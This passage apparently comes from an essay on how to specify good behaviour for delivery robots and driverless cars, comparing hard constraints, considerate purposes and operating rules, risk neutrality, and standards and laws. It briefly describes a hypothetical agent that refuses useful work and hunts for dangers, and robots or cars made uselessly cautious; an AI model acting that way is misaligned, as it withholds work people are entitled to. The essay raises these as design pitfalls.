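Starting with the purpose also gives the company choices that it loses once it has built the robot. It could make the robot 40 cm wide, use a cargo bike on the road, or let customers collect their meals from a locker. In *Humanoid Factors*, Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026) make the related argument that developers of human-shaped robots should ask whether a robot should act at all, and on whose authority, as well as whether it can avoid collisions. They also warn that the usual measures of task completion do not capture how people experience a robot.

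### Can anyone check a considerate purpose?

Constraints have the advantage of being easier to check. An inspector can measure 90 cm with a tape, but "without making the pavement worse" is much vaguer. Mistakes in constraints are also easier to find. The 2017 RSS paper puts the safe distance for a pedestrian running at 10 km/h at roughly 15 metres, but the values it gives produce about 5 metres. Anyone with a calculator can find that discrepancy, while an error in a robot's learned estimate of how much it annoys people would be much harder to find.

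Statistics are little help with rare harms. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want driverless cars to kill no more than one person per billion hours of driving. They estimate that demonstrating this would take about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles, and that developers would have to repeat the driving after every change to the planning software. A car that killed someone every 100 million hours on average, ten times too often, would still have about a 37% chance of driving 100 million hours without killing anyone.

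But the additional harms that a considerate purpose helps prevent are mainly small and frequent. Suppose a city decides that robots may force no more than one person in 10,000 off the kerb. If observers watched 30,000 encounters and saw nobody forced off, they could be about 95% confident that the rate was below the limit. The fleet in the Santa Monica example would have that many encounters in two days, though observers would need much longer to watch them all. Observers can therefore check the purpose if the company turns it into something they can count.

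Constraints can also be vaguer than they look. Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023) argue in *Designing robots that do no harm* that even "do no harm" leaves designers to decide which harms matter and how far a robot's responsibility extends. They contrast a robot vacuum cleaner that bumps someone's toe with a driverless car that runs over someone's foot. Few people would hold the owner to the same standard in both cases.

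### Caution, surveillance and delay

A robot that took the considerate purpose literally would stay in its depot, because any robot on the pavement takes up space. The company can avoid this by choosing a sensible baseline, such as the courier who would otherwise have carried the meal, and by letting the robot cause small delays. Constraints can also make a machine too cautious. Koopman and colleagues warn that few people would want a car that always left as much distance as it would need on an icy hill. There is little evidence yet that people exploit cautious machines.

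The purpose should cover only the robot's own actions. Weld and Etzioni considered an agent that also stopped people from harming themselves and guessed that users would find it extremely annoying. They thought it might refuse useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers it could prevent.

That much watching would also be bad for privacy. A robot that gives a wheelchair user more weight than someone in a bus queue has to recognise the wheelchair, and so collects information about a stranger's disability without her consent. Processing the images on board and deleting them would help, but she cannot check whether the company does this. For privacy, a constraint that the robot leave enough room for a wheelchair everywhere is clearly better than including people in its purpose, because the robot then only has to measure the pavement.

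It is also hard to decide whose interests the purpose should include. Customers want speed, pedestrians want space, and some residents would prefer no robots at all. In *Socially Cognizant Robotics for a Technology Enhanced Society*, Dana, Andrews and colleagues (2023) treat who may influence a robot, and when, as an unresolved question. Setting a constraint involves the same choice about whose interests count, but makes it less visible. A 90 cm gap may suit someone in a wheelchair but not a blind person walking arm in arm with a guide. If the company writes down how it weighs a minute of a pedestrian's time against a minute of a customer's, the city can at least object to the figure.

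Finally, all this takes time, and delay can also do harm. Waymo's cars have injured far fewer pedestrians per mile than the benchmark for human drivers. If that advantage is real, keeping the cars off the road for a year to improve how they behave around people could lead to more injuries than it prevented. This objection is strong for cars but weak for the delivery robot, because delaying the robot mainly means that people get their dinner some other way.

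Even for cars, developers do not have to finish this work before the first journey. Dana and colleagues suggest that every robot system will have unintended consequences that may only become fully clear after deployment, so developers should plan to collect feedback and make changes. That is a good reason to start on a few streets. Operating rules also have drawbacks. *Vision Zero* notes that cutting a speed limit from 50 to 30 km/h lengthens journeys by about two-thirds, although it can also mean that a pedestrian hit by a car is mildly injured rather than killed.

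### How much risk may a machine impose?

Weighing people's interests also means deciding how to treat risk. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma (2022) points out that designers usually aim for machines that maximise expected value. Such a machine is *risk neutral*, meaning it ranks gambles only by their average result, however widely the results vary.

In one of Thoma's examples, a rescue centre can save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. A risk-neutral machine takes the gamble, which saves 1.5 people on average. It would still gamble if the chance fell to 34%. She thinks many people would save the one person for certain, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral.

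In another example, a driverless car approaches a person stumbling beside the road. If it stays in its lane, there is a 0.3% chance that it will kill her. If it changes lanes, there is a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. A risk-neutral car changes lanes, because that lowers the expected number of deaths from 0.003 to 0.002. A human driver might stay in the lane to avoid any chance of killing two people.

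According to Thoma, the right choice depends on whom the machine is acting for, a question she calls the *moral proxy problem*. If it stands in for an individual driver, it should be able to share a reasonable driver's dislike of risk. If it stands in for the designer or regulator, who in effect makes the same choice for every car, the total number of deaths matters most. Across 100,000 such cases, staying in the lane would kill about 300 people and changing lanes about 200. The chance that changing lanes would kill more than 250 is about 0.7%.

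Machines that act for individual drivers would almost certainly kill more people overall. If they acted for designers or regulators instead, they would make choices that many users would reject, and would give governments and companies control over decisions that people used to make for themselves.

Thoma's figures assume that the 100,000 cases are independent, but cars that share software also share its mistakes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the software has underestimated the danger of changing lanes by a factor of three. If it has, changing lanes would kill about 600 people. Changing lanes would still cause fewer deaths on average, 240 against 300, but there would be a one-in-ten chance of a much worse result, however many times the cars made the choice. A regulator could reasonably be somewhat risk-averse about a whole fleet for that reason.

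The stumbling pedestrian is neither the user nor the designer. Of Thoma's candidates, only a regulator who represents society at large acts on her behalf, which favours the regulator's point of view when a machine endangers strangers. But total expected harm doesn't show who bears the risk. Thoma notes that harming one particular person for certain has the same expected value as tossing a coin to decide which of two people to harm. Similarly, a delivery company that minimised total delay might send every robot past the same wheelchair user's front door. A constraint on how often robots may hold up any one person would prevent this.

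### What the rules require

The international standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers road vehicles that are dangerous even though nothing has broken, like the Uber car in Tempe. While the standard was being drafted, Koopman and colleagues described it as dividing driving situations into known safe, known unsafe, unknown safe and unknown unsafe. Engineers try to shrink the known unsafe group and find as many of the unknown dangers as they can with a given effort. NHTSA used the standard's vocabulary in its letter about emergency scenes when it complained of a "functional insufficiency".

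This search partly answers the complaint that constraints cover only foreseen harms, because it makes engineers look for more harms. But the process starts with what the manufacturer wants the vehicle to do. Engineers may restrict or modify that function to make it safe enough, so the standard mostly combines constraints with operating rules.

The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 takes a similar approach to personal care robots, such as those that fetch things for people at home. Designers first reduce hazards through the robot's design, including its shape and speed. They then add protective functions, such as stopping before a collision, and warn users about the remaining risks. These are mainly constraints against injury, so they do little for someone the robot blocks but doesn't injure.

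The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 and due to apply from January 2027, requires autonomous mobile machines either to work inside a protected area or to detect people and obstacles nearby. Where relevant, a supervisor must be able to stop them remotely. These are operating rules and constraints too, but the regulation also requires manufacturers to address the psychological stress people may feel when sharing a space with a machine. To do that well, a manufacturer would have to find out how people felt about its robots.

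Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes closest to setting a purpose. It requires the government to publish safety principles designed to make the roads safer overall and authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a higher standard than average drivers. The Act also uses operating rules. The government authorises vehicles for particular places and circumstances, and can license companies to oversee journeys with nobody at the wheel. But the Act's purpose is limited to safety, so a car that was safe and legal but inconsiderate could pass unless the principles covered how it treats other people.

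### Using all three

The three approaches can work together if the designer decides which takes priority. The delivery robot could treat the 90 cm gap and the ramps as constraints, since losing access is serious and the rules are easy to check. It could then choose the remaining route with the lowest total delay for everyone. The company could limit the robot to streets where it has tested both the constraints and the route choice, with staff on call.

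Koopman and colleagues propose something similar for cars. They divide driving conditions into small categories, such as flat dry roads and icy hills, and prove that the car is safe within each. With the values used earlier, the car could follow at 26 metres where it could rely on its brakes, and would need 58 metres only where it could not. It would have to recognise correctly which conditions it was in.

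Sometimes a robot cannot satisfy every constraint. Suppose a van parks on the pavement beside the robot, leaving a strip 1.2 metres wide. The robot is 60 cm wide, so it can't leave 90 cm clear whether it moves or stays. With constraints alone, it has no permitted action and can only stop and wait for a member of staff, like the driverless cars in the blackout. If it also takes other people's time into account, it has a reason to back out straight away, because that blocks the pavement for 10 seconds instead of several minutes. Staff can look at the recording afterwards and decide whether robots should use that street.
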